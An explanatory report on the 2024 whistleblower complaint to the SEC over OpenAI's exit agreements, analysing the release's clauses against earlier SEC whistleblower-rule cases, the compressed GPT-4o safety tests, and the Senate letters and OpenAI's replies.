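# The OpenAI whistleblower complaint to the SEC and the open-weight debate of July 2024

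## OpenAI's exit agreements and US whistleblower law before July 2024

On 13 July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, that the company's contracts illegally kept staff from reporting to the authorities. In the same week, people in AI safety and policy argued over whether developers should let anyone download their most powerful models. Zvi Mowshowitz covered both matters in his weekly AI newsletter on 18 July. The newsletter is one commentator's account of the week and is openly hostile to OpenAI.

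The argument about downloads concerns a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw the copies others have already made. Meta's Llama models were the best-known examples in 2024. Users reach a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor them, cut them off or withdraw the model.

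### How the contracts became public

The controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements began in May 2024, two months before the complaint surfaced. In the middle of that month, Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its long-term safety team with him, both resigned. Leike's first public statement was two words long. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an article published by the news site Vox on 17 May, Piper (2024) gave a reason why former staff were so quiet. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release, an agreement giving up legal claims against the company. The release came with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids revealing specified information, and a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the other party. The ban on criticism lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the NDA existed violated it.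 Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

That stake was a large part of employees' pay. Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, put a typical package at a base salary of $300,000 plus a yearly grant of about $500,000 in "profit participation units", OpenAI's form of equity. An employee with two years of grants vested would have had around $1 million at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement and believed that this meant giving up his units. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Exodus* (2024), the units made up 85 percent of his family's net worth. His refusal mattered to everyone else because people who had signed the agreement could not mention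 it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 18 May. He confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity, but wrote that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so. He added that he had not known about the provision but should have. If OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, Kokotajlo did not lose his units, though he had left expecting to.

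Four days later Piper published a second article in Vox with the documents, which are hard to reconcile with Altman's account. The papers that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity gave it wide power to cancel a former employee's units or block their sale, and Altman had signed them on 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter that made keeping the units conditional on signing a release within 60 days. These signatures don't prove that either man read every clause, but Kwon told staff in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Mowshowitz (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI Fallout* that OpenAI was still issuing such exit papers on 29 April.

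The documents also show how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, they had seven days, and when they asked for more time to find a lawyer, company representatives held to the deadline or warned that not signing could affect their equity. One man declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped mentioning cancellation and told him instead that he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which holders of a private company's equity can turn it into cash. Equity that can never be sold is worth little to its owner, so this threat had the same effect as a threat of cancellation, even though Altman could truthfully write that the company had taken nothing back. When asked about this, OpenAI replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it expected no change.

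In a message to former staff on 23 May, OpenAI said that, whether or not they had signed, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company said it would drop the non-disparagement language from its standard exit papers and release past signatories from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". This exception applied to people who had negotiated the same promise from OpenAI in return. Kwon apologised for the distress.

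The memo's legal effect is debatable. Mowshowitz doubted that it bound OpenAI at all, since the former employees had given nothing in exchange for it and nobody had signed a new contract. That argument is weaker than he suggests, because American courts can enforce a promise that someone has reasonably relied on. He also noted, correctly, that the memo did not change the company's control over tender offers. The passages that Bloomberg and CNBC quoted cover equity, disparagement and soliciting OpenAI's staff or customers. They do not mention confidentiality or tell former employees that they are free to go to a regulator, an omission that attracted less notice in May.

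Some of those employees wanted considerably more. On 4 June 2024 Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published an open letter from thirteen current and former employees of AI companies. Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six of those eleven withheld their names. Three of the field's most senior scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The letter called on AI companies to accept four principles:

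- to make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism through a person's vested economic benefits;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with the public as well, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

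The last of these was the most demanding, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that employees should first use a proper anonymous channel once one existed, but wanted staff to remain free to go public until then. They asked companies for promises because existing whistleblower statutes "focus on illegal activity", while many of the dangers that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

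### What the SEC's rule forbids

The statute that the July complainants invoked has this same limit, but gives strong protection within it. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which added a section on whistleblowers to the main federal law on securities trading. The SEC (2011) adopted the detailed rules in *Securities Whistleblower Incentives and Protections*, and they took effect on 12 August 2011. Under Rule 21F-17(a), which concerns contracts, no person "may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for certain information covered by a lawyer's duties to a client.

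A contract can violate Rule 21F-17(a) even if the company never enforces it. The rule bans "any action to impede" and mentions enforcement only as something the ban includes. Giving an employee a document to sign is also an action. If the document requires the company's permission before she discusses certain matters with anyone, and threatens her with dismissal otherwise, she has a reason to keep quiet from the day she signs. The more effective the clause is, the less likely anyone is to find a case of the company using it. Altman's defence that OpenAI had never carried out its threat would therefore not dispose of a charge under the rule, whatever its merit on the question of equity.

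Companies usually fix this with a carve-out, a sentence that exempts reports to regulators from the contract's restrictions. An NDA with a clear carve-out can still protect trade secrets from competitors and the press, because the rule covers only communication with the SEC. The rule does not give anyone a right to talk to a journalist, and it does not protect every concern about AI. An employee who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon has no securities violation to report on that ground alone, but she may have one if the company has misled its investors about how it tests for the danger.

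Congress also created a financial incentive to come forward. A whistleblower qualifies for an award by voluntarily giving the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. The award is between 10 and 30 percent of what the authorities collect, and the SEC sets the percentage. If a tip leads to a $10 million penalty but the SEC collects only $6 million, the whistleblower receives between $600,000 and $1.8 million.

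A company can therefore discourage reports without forbidding them. An employee who has waived any future award may still go to the SEC, but she would risk her career with no prospect of payment. The SEC treats such a waiver as a breach of the rule in itself.

### The KBR order

Nearly four years passed before the SEC brought a case over the wording of a confidentiality agreement. On 1 April 2015, it announced a case against KBR, a Houston engineering company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and described it as the first of its kind (SEC, 2015, *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements*).

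The SEC's settled order, *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), describes how the company's investigators handled employees' allegations of misconduct. They interviewed witnesses, often including the person who had complained, and had them sign a form at the start. The form prohibited them from discussing the interview or its subject matter "without the prior authorization of the Law Department", and warned that they could lose their jobs for unauthorised disclosure. It made no exception for the SEC. KBR had used the form since before the rule existed and kept using it afterwards.

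The SEC knew of no case in which the form had stopped an employee from reporting or in which KBR had tried to enforce it. It still found that KBR had violated the rule, because the language itself impeded communication by requiring witnesses to go through the company's lawyers before speaking to the regulator. KBR took the lack of known cases as vindication, and its chief executive, Stuart Bradie, said there were none "because we have never done so".

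KBR paid $130,000 and amended the form to say that employees could report possible violations of federal law to any government agency without asking the Law Department first or telling the company afterwards. It also agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact the US employees who had signed the old form since August 2011, send them the order, and tell them they did not need anyone's permission to report. Without that notice, people who had signed the old form would have gone on believing they needed permission.

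The order has limited weight as legal authority because KBR settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the order states that they bind no one else. It shows how the SEC reads its own rule, which is enough to persuade most companies to settle, but a court deciding a contested case might read the rule more narrowly.

### Why the rule reaches a company with no listed shares

Unlike KBR, OpenAI was not a public company in 2024, so readers of the July news reasonably asked what authority the SEC had over it.

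The federal law against securities fraud applies whether or not the securities trade on an exchange, although listing brings a company extra duties, such as publishing regular accounts. A private company that sells a stake to investors by making false statements can break that law, and its employees may be the only people who know the statements are false. OpenAI had outside investors and a valuation of about $80 billion, paid its staff partly in units, and sometimes ran tender offers in which they sold those units. The SEC would have had little difficulty treating such interests as securities. The SEC's whistleblower rule also applies to any "person" and does not mention listing.

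In September 2023 the SEC announced a settlement with Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska (SEC, 2023, *SEC Charges Privately Held Monolith Resources*). From February 2020 until early March 2023, Monolith had required certain departing employees to waive any whistleblower award. It agreed to pay $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The amount took into account that Monolith had already told the former employees that the agreements did not limit their right to an award. Jason Burt, director of the SEC's Denver office, said the rule's requirements applied to "both private and public companies".

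KKC's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* (2023) adds that twenty-two people had signed, and that this was the first such charge against a private company that was neither a broker nor an investment adviser. KKC is the law firm of Stephen Kohn, who later represented the OpenAI whistleblowers, so it had an interest in a broad reading of the case. Its account is still useful because it shows that Monolith's agreements preserved the employee's right to file a charge with any federal, state or local agency. The SEC objected to the waiver anyway, since a company could not let employees report to the regulator but make them give up the reward for doing so.

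Keith Paul Bishop's *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* observed that the rule's wording could seemingly apply to anyone. It is fair to wonder whether Congress gave the SEC power over, for example, a private dispute between two people with no securities business. That doubt has less force for OpenAI, which issued equity to the employees whose contracts were at issue.

The penalties were a weaker deterrent than the law behind them. Monolith's was smaller than the base salary that Getahun reported for one OpenAI employee, and both Monolith's and KBR's were well below the $1 million at which a whistleblower could expect an award. But the earlier cases showed which clauses to look for. According to KKC, the SEC had already acted against companies that made employees give up awards, get consent before disclosing information to a regulator, refrain from contacting regulators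 on their own initiative, or notify the company soon after contacting them. The whistleblowers' letter of July 2024 accused OpenAI of the first two.

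## What the whistleblowers alleged and what the published contract says

The whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC in June 2024. On 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, sent a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, the agency's chair, urging an immediate investigation. The Washington Post made both public on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). The newspaper got the letter from the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa. Grassley's staff said that legally protected whistleblowers had supplied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Kohn did not reveal how many clients he had, and wrote only of "one or more" whistleblowers.

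His firm kept the complaint itself confidential. Kohn, in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, described it as a request to investigate both the NDAs and any "underlying issues or misconduct" that they might have intimidated employees out of disclosing. He gave no hint of what that misconduct was, so the letter is the main public guide to the allegations. In KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the firm listed four violations:

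- non-disparagement clauses with no exemption for telling the SEC about securities violations;
- a requirement to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities;
- a duty to keep agreements secret when the agreements themselves contained securities violations;
- a waiver of the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, including those with investors, and to make the company tell all current and former employees about the violations and their right to report. He also asked it to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to order the company to undo the "chilling effect" of its past practices. To show urgency, he cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but an executive order cannot widen a rule that covers only securities violations.

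The letter sometimes refers to "prior NDAs", and Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) noted it was unclear whether the agreements were still in effect. Kohn acknowledged that OpenAI seemed to be changing its contracts, but argued that this should not spare the company, since the SEC had sanctioned KBR even though KBR agreed to correct its form.

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures". She added that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This was a weak answer to a complaint about contracts, because an employee who has signed a secrecy agreement, with her equity at stake, cannot safely assume that a separate company policy overrides it. Wong's statement also did not mention the consent requirement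 or the awards.

### Explicit bans or missing exemptions

Mowshowitz took the letter to mean that OpenAI's contracts were "explicitly saying no to whistleblowing" by requiring staff to get permission before going to a regulator and to surrender any award. He thought this was worse than having a confidentiality clause that fails to exempt reports to the SEC. He accepted that the agency regularly fines companies for that omission, but he found such cases "a little ticky-tacky".

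A commenter under his post doubted this. Suppose a contract forbids an employee to disclose confidential information to anyone without permission and lets the employer recover whatever she earns by doing so, but never mentions regulators. The commenter argued that the SEC would still treat it as a threat against whistleblowers and a demand that they give up their awards, because the general wording covers reports to the SEC. A lawyer writing to the SEC would naturally describe the contract the same way. On this reading, the letter could be about a standard Silicon Valley NDA whose drafter never thought about securities law.

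Some coverage favoured the stronger reading. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported that the agreements "prohibited employees from communicating with the SEC", which goes further than the four allegations. Kohn told The Washington Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret laws if they reported violations to federal authorities. His list of violations does not include that charge.

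The dispute matters more for judging OpenAI's intentions than for deciding whether it broke the rule, because the SEC has penalised companies for both kinds of contract.

### How the SEC treated similar wording

The J.P. Morgan case of January 2024 supports the commenter, because the SEC described a general duty of silence as a prohibition on reporting. J.P. Morgan Securities, the bank's brokerage and investment-advice business, paid $18 million over releases it asked retail clients to sign between March 2020 and July 2023, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). The clients had received credits or settlements of more than $1,000. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan to pay $18M for blocking client contact with SEC* (2024) explained that they could answer an inquiry from the SEC but otherwise had to keep quiet about the agreement and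 the account. Debevoise's *SEC Brings Whistleblower Action Over Retail Client Agreements* (2024), a law firm's analysis, quotes the SEC's finding that these terms "prohibited clients from affirmatively reporting to the Commission staff". Debevoise attributes that finding to the lack of an explicit exception.

The SEC has taken the same view of consent requirements. In August 2016 BlueLinx, an Atlanta distributor of building products, agreed to pay $265,000. Most of its severance agreements forbade former employees to share confidential information unless the law compelled them to, and even then they had to notify the company or get its lawyers' consent. The SEC objected that none of these clauses let an employee volunteer information to it (*In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc*, 2016).

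Brink's, a security company, agreed to pay $400,000 in June 2022. It had required employees to get written approval before disclosing confidential information to any third party. In 2015, shortly after the KBR case, it added damages of $75,000 for a breach (SEC, 2022). Brink's told executives about their whistleblower rights in new severance agreements from January 2017, but kept the old wording for ordinary staff until April 2019. NYU SEED's *The Brink's Company* quotes a passage of the order saying that employees had to choose between "identifying themselves to the company as whistleblowers" and risking $75,000 plus legal fees.

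In her statement *A Caution on the Limits of Authority*, SEC commissioner Peirce (2022) agreed that Brink's had broken the rule. But she objected to the agency's remedy, a contract term protecting reports to every government agency, because the SEC's authority covers only reports to itself. She added that other companies had no duty to copy the wording. If she is right, the rule covers Kohn's allegation about "federal authorities" only as far as it concerns reports to the SEC.

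The commenter's argument works less well for awards. In the cases Kohn cited on this point whose wording is described below, employees had expressly given up money, so the SEC did not have to infer a waiver from a general duty of secrecy. In 2013 BlueLinx added a sentence to its agreements that said employees could file a charge with agencies including the SEC, but had to give up "any monetary recovery" connected with that charge. About 160 people signed agreements with the new terms.

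Health Net, a health insurer, went further in its attempt to comply. Its 2011 severance agreement expressly required employees to waive SEC whistleblower awards, and about 600 people signed it. In June 2013 the company deleted that waiver and added a sentence allowing employees to communicate directly with any government regulator, but they still had to waive any individual payment from a proceeding based on what they told an agency. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Health Net, Inc* (2016), found that both versions violated the rule, although the agency knew of nobody who had kept quiet because of them. Health Net agreed to pay $340,000. BlackRock, the investment manager, paid the same amount in January 2017 over a waiver in its separation agreements.

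The SEC charged BlueLinx and Health Net over contracts that made employees waive whistleblower awards, even though both contracts had an exception for reporting. It did the same to Monolith in 2023. BlueLinx's penalty comes to about $1,650 for each person who signed the 2013 terms, and Health Net's to less than $600 per person.

### What the published release contains

In the version of the general release that Vox published, OpenAI (2024) included a paragraph corresponding to each of the four allegations.

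| Allegation | Restriction in the release | Exception in the same paragraph | SEC precedent cited by Kohn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparagement ban with no exemption for the SEC | Paragraph 14: no disparaging statements to any third party in a manner calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation | Rights that "cannot be waived by agreement"; compliance with a law or official order | Brink's |
| Consent before disclosure | Paragraph 12: no disclosure of proprietary information without the chief operating officer's written consent | None | KBR, BlueLinx, Brink's |
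| Secrecy of the agreement | Paragraph 10: terms and settlement amount secret forever, except from advisers and close family | Disclosure that the law requires; rights that cannot be waived | J.P. Morgan Securities |
| Waiver of awards | Paragraph 5: no monetary recovery if an agency pursues claims on the employee's behalf | Filing charges with agencies and giving them information | BlueLinx, Health Net, BlackRock |

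Paragraph 12 required the chief operating officer's consent to disclose proprietary information, which OpenAI defined to include its policies, practices, staffing and "contract provisions". An employee would therefore have needed permission to show the SEC an unlawful contract. The paragraph does not mention regulators and covers the SEC only because it covers disclosure to anyone, as the commenter suspected.

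Paragraph 5 is even harder to reconcile with an explicit ban, because it ends by stating that "nothing herein shall preclude" the employee from filing charges, giving information or taking part in an investigation before any state or federal agency. A company that wanted to forbid reports to the government is unlikely to have included that sentence. The sentence also gives OpenAI a better defence than KBR had, since KBR's form made no exception.

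The defence has gaps. The sentence names two agencies as examples, one for employment discrimination and one for labour relations, and omits the SEC. Its wording suggests that it covers information given to an existing claim, hearing or investigation, so it does not clearly protect someone who sends the first tip. Paragraphs 10 and 14 contain wider exceptions for rights that cannot be waived, but these are little help to an employee who does not know which rights those are. A good lawyer would probably have told her that she could go to the SEC, but the seven-day deadline left little time to find one.

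Employees had also signed a separate confidentiality agreement when they joined OpenAI. Under paragraph 12 of the release, that agreement remained in full force, "unaffected by this Agreement", so the permission in paragraph 5 may not have applied to it. The release refers to the earlier agreement as Exhibit A, but the file that Vox published does not include it.

Based on this document, the disparagement allegation looks like the weakest of the four. A confidential report to a regulator is not obviously a statement calculated to harm a company's reputation, and the SEC's summary of the Brink's case concerns only confidentiality. Kohn could have made more use of another sentence in paragraph 14, which required the employee to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly of any order from a court or agency. If the SEC had ordered her to produce documents, she would have had to tell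 the company. BlueLinx had a similar clause. Law360 noted that the games company Activision Blizzard agreed to a $35 million settlement in 2023 in a case that involved departing staff promising to tell the company if a regulator contacted them.

The secrecy clause in paragraph 10 resembles J.P. Morgan's. Both contracts let a person answer a legal demand but did not clearly permit them to volunteer the agreement to the SEC. OpenAI could reply that paragraph 5 permits employees to inform agencies. But that permission came five paragraphs earlier, and an employee who believed the release itself was unlawful would still have read in paragraph 10 that she could show it to almost nobody.

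### The waiver and the threat to equity

The waiver is Mowshowitz's best evidence, since OpenAI did put in writing that employees would give up money connected with government proceedings. It is less clear whether this included SEC awards. Paragraph 5 concerns cases in which an agency pursues claims "on Employee's behalf", which describes a discrimination case, where the agency may recover lost wages for the worker. The SEC instead brings cases on behalf of the public and pays whistleblowers for their information.

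A second waiver, at the end of paragraph 20, is closer to what the whistleblowers alleged. That paragraph requires private arbitration of disputes but says this does not stop the employee from communicating with government agencies. Much of the wording is nearly identical to the model paragraph that BlueLinx promised the SEC it would use after 2016. Employment lawyers widely use such phrases, so the match does not prove that OpenAI's drafter had read the BlueLinx order. But BlueLinx's paragraph ends by preserving the employee's right to an award, while OpenAI's ends with the employee waiving "any further monetary or other recovery from OpenAI" for taking part in an investigation.

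OpenAI could argue that the words "from OpenAI" exclude SEC awards from the waiver, because the government pays them. The waivers used by BlueLinx and Health Net had no such limit, so the two orders do not settle whether this reasonable argument is correct. The SEC would probably answer that an employee would not make that distinction, and that a contract can discourage her from reporting even if a court would later read it in her favour. The fourth allegation is therefore plausible on this document but unproven. Mowshowitz's description of a clause "explicitly saying that you waive the right to whistleblower compensation" fits Health Net's 2011 agreement better than OpenAI's release.

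Paragraph 11 does not show which of the two readings is correct, but it makes the problem more serious under either one. If an employee broke the secrecy or disparagement terms, OpenAI could claim damages, legal fees and the equity she had kept by signing. For someone with two years of vested grants, that equity was worth roughly thirteen times the sum in the Brink's contract. The bad drafting of the exemption is more harmful as a result, because an employee who misread it could lose so much money.

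No part of the release, including paragraph 11, contains a threat of criminal prosecution. If OpenAI made the threat that Kohn described, it did so in another document.

### What the release cannot settle

Kohn's firm attached OpenAI's agreements to the complaint as exhibits but has kept the details confidential, so the release that Vox published may not be among them. The letter also covers more than exit papers. It refers to contracts that employees had to sign "to obtain employment, severance payments, and other financial consideration", and one of those could contain the explicit ban that Mowshowitz described. The published release supports the commenter's reading of three allegations and does not settle the fourth, but it cannot show what the whistleblowers gave the SEC.

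An agreement from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, shows how easily OpenAI could have avoided most of the ambiguity. In July 2024 Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who had worked with Anthropic, disclosed the main clauses of the agreement he had signed on leaving. Like OpenAI's, it included a non-disparagement clause and required secrecy about its terms and existence. But both sides made the same promises, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to represent him.

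The non-disparagement clause also provided that nothing in "this clause or agreement" would prevent either side from reporting a crime to the police or a regulatory breach to a regulator, or from taking part in a resulting investigation. This exemption applied to the whole agreement, including the secrecy clause, so Nanda did not have to work out which of his rights the law allowed him to waive.

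His agreement is still limited evidence about Anthropic's general practice. It was one consultant's contract, and he kept some of its exceptions private. It also relied on British employment law, which voids any term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, so lawyers there have good reason to exempt such disclosures whatever the company's attitude to whistleblowers.

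## The Senate's questions, OpenAI's answers and what became of the complaint

Another report about OpenAI reached the Senate in the same week as the whistleblowers' letter. On 12 July, a day before it published the letter, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o, its newest model, into a single week to meet a launch date in May. The two stories were connected because the employees who knew about the rushed tests had contracts that discouraged them from talking.

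### One week of tests

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It later wrote its own procedure for measuring catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was the first major model to go through it. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, but objected that OpenAI was treating its new procedure as an afterthought.

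A member of the team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". His team had held dry runs in the preceding weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and promised to allow more time in future.

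Mowshowitz did not believe that anyone could test a new frontier model properly in a week. He thought a week allowed time only for superficial or automated checks, and he pointed out that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for months. The use of human evaluators suggests that he overstated this. His argument for why the tests mattered was stronger. He had never considered GPT-4o dangerous, since it was not much more capable than GPT-4, but OpenAI could know that only by running the tests.

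The fallback plan is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because it means the company had fixed the launch date without committing to a particular model. But the plan depended on the evaluators spotting a problem within the week, and on the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the results, having time to understand them. The testers had warned the group that its time would be short.

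OpenAI later published scores that rated GPT-4o low risk in three of four categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion, so the employees were right to expect a pass. The scores do not show that a week of testing would have been enough to catch a more dangerous model, which was the purpose of the procedure. In 2026 OpenAI split up the team that had run these tests and assigned biological and cyber risks to separate senior staff, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

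### Twelve questions and Kwon's reply

Grassley reacted first. In a written statement on 13 July, reported by ABC News, he said that OpenAI's practices "appear to cast a chilling effect" on whistleblowers and that its non-disclosure agreements had to change. On 22 July Brian Schatz of Hawaii led four other senators (Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King) in sending Altman twelve questions, with a deadline of 13 August. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), cites both of the Post's stories. Most of the questions were about safety and security, such as whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release, how it protected its models from theft, and whether government agencies could test the next model before the public got it.

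In their questions about employment, the senators recognised that a former employee could keep her equity and still be unable to sell it. They asked OpenAI to give up any other means of penalising public criticism, "such as the ability to prevent employees from selling their equity" in tender offers. They had also found that OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers requires them to ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a safe channel, and they asked whether OpenAI did the same.

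Jason Kwon replied on 31 July, two weeks before the deadline. According to NDTV (2024), he wrote that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreement was mutual. He said the company had introduced an "Integrity Line" in March 2024 so that staff could raise concerns anonymously, including about AI safety. He said OpenAI's employee handbook prohibited retaliation and told staff they could report to any government agency.

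On tender offers, Kwon wrote that OpenAI "has never canceled a current or former employee's vested equity" and would not do so. That did not answer the question, which was about selling equity. If OpenAI had no plan to exclude anyone, as its answer to Vox in May implied, it would have given up very little by promising the senators that it wouldn't. Without that promise, a former employee who wanted to criticise the company still had to consider whether doing so might stop her from selling her equity.

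Kwon's answer about computing power was also incomplete. In July 2023 OpenAI had announced that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour a commitment of 20 percent "of its computing resources". Kwon said yes, and described the promise as covering AI safety work across the company rather than a particular team.

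Mowshowitz called this a lie. Kwon was right that OpenAI had not reserved the computing power for one team, since the 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI had reserved it for a specific problem, which was different from making current products safer. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which becomes a smaller share of its total with every new data centre. Kwon's wording was consistent with that limit, but a senator could easily have missed the limit.

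### The letters from Grassley, Warren and Trahan

On 1 August Grassley (2024) sent Altman three questions of his own. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records on 19 and 29 July. His spokesperson said the company had not yet provided the documents, according to a Washington Post article in the Press Herald.

Grassley asked how often since 2023 employees had sought OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed. This was a good way to learn how the consent requirement worked in practice. A refusal would have been strong evidence for the whistleblowers, but a count of zero would have meant much less, because it would have missed any employees who were afraid to ask. He also asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced over the same period and how each had ended.

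Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, responded that the company had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees" in May. Her statement was broader than what Kwon had written the day before because she left out the exception for mutual agreements. She also said OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan questioned the value of that policy on 8 August, in a letter that Warren's office (2024) published. They asked whether the handbook or the employment agreement governs if the two conflict. OpenAI's spokespeople had repeatedly answered complaints about the contracts by pointing to the policy, which was a good answer only if the handbook took priority.

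Warren and Trahan also asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. The answers would have shown whether employees trusted the line. The rest of the letter dealt with product safety and with Altman's personal investments, which they feared might give him a reason to release products quickly.

| Question about contracts or whistleblowing | Asked by | OpenAI's public answer |
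|---|---|---|
| Will it enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Schatz and four others | No, except mutual ones |
| Will it drop other penalties, such as exclusion from share sales? | Schatz and four others | It will not cancel vested equity; nothing on sales |
| Does it follow the whistleblower rules it sets for suppliers? | Schatz and four others | It has an anonymous line and a ban on retaliation |
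| Has it rewritten the restrictive agreements, and can it supply copies? | Grassley | It has updated its documents; no copies by 1 August |
| How many employees asked to inform federal authorities? | Grassley | None known |
| How many SEC investigations has it faced since 2023? | Grassley | None known |
| Does the handbook or the contract govern? | Warren and Trahan | None known |

OpenAI could leave questions unanswered because a letter from members of Congress is not a subpoena. Grassley was also writing as the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled. Kwon still responded to the letters by putting the promise on non-disparagement in writing to the Senate, which made it more awkward for OpenAI to break. But the letters did not lead OpenAI to publish the new contracts, so outsiders could not check whether it had fixed the wording the whistleblowers complained about.

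### What the SEC did

Kohn told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint. The agency declined to comment, and the newspaper could not determine whether it had opened an investigation. The whistleblowers' letter, which Law360 posted, had also asked the commissioners to review OpenAI's efforts to comply. As of early December 2026, no SEC charge, settlement or closing statement about OpenAI's contracts is public.

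The SEC may have investigated the complaint without saying so, because it conducts investigations in private and does not normally announce when it drops one. A long inquiry that ended without charges would look the same from outside as a complaint that nobody pursued. The SEC could also still bring a case. It generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, and OpenAI was still issuing the old exit papers at the end of April 2024, so the SEC should be able to seek penalties over the last of them until spring 2029.

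Kohn had also said that the agreements might violate federal laws against obstruction of justice. Prosecutors would have to bring such a case, and none is public either.

Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (March 2026) reports that the SEC under the current administration has "de-emphasized" cases under Rule 21F-17, the rule at issue in the complaint. The SEC paid whistleblowers $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, which Debevoise calls a steep decline and attributes partly to closer scrutiny of claims. Debevoise still advises companies to check their confidentiality agreements against the rule, since a later administration could enforce it more strictly.

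The cases have not stopped completely. On 22 May 2026 Foot Locker, the shoe retailer, settled with the SEC over separation agreements signed by 148 former staff, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The agreements allowed them to take part in SEC investigations of the company but made them waive "any award of monetary or other benefits" that resulted. Foot Locker paid $148,000, or $1,000 for each agreement. The SEC took into account that the company acted promptly to comply once SEC staff approached it.

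This weakens OpenAI's position on one point, because it shows that the SEC's new leadership still objects to contracts that permit reporting but take away the reward. But Foot Locker's waiver, unlike OpenAI's, was not limited to money from the company, so OpenAI's best defence remains untested.

Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes Foot Locker's penalty as a significant decrease from many earlier ones. That is true of the total, but Foot Locker paid more per agreement than Health Net did. The SEC pays no whistleblower award when the penalty is below $1 million. At Foot Locker's rate, OpenAI's penalty would exceed that amount only if more than a thousand people had signed its agreements, so the OpenAI whistleblowers could receive no award even if their complaint about the contracts succeeded.

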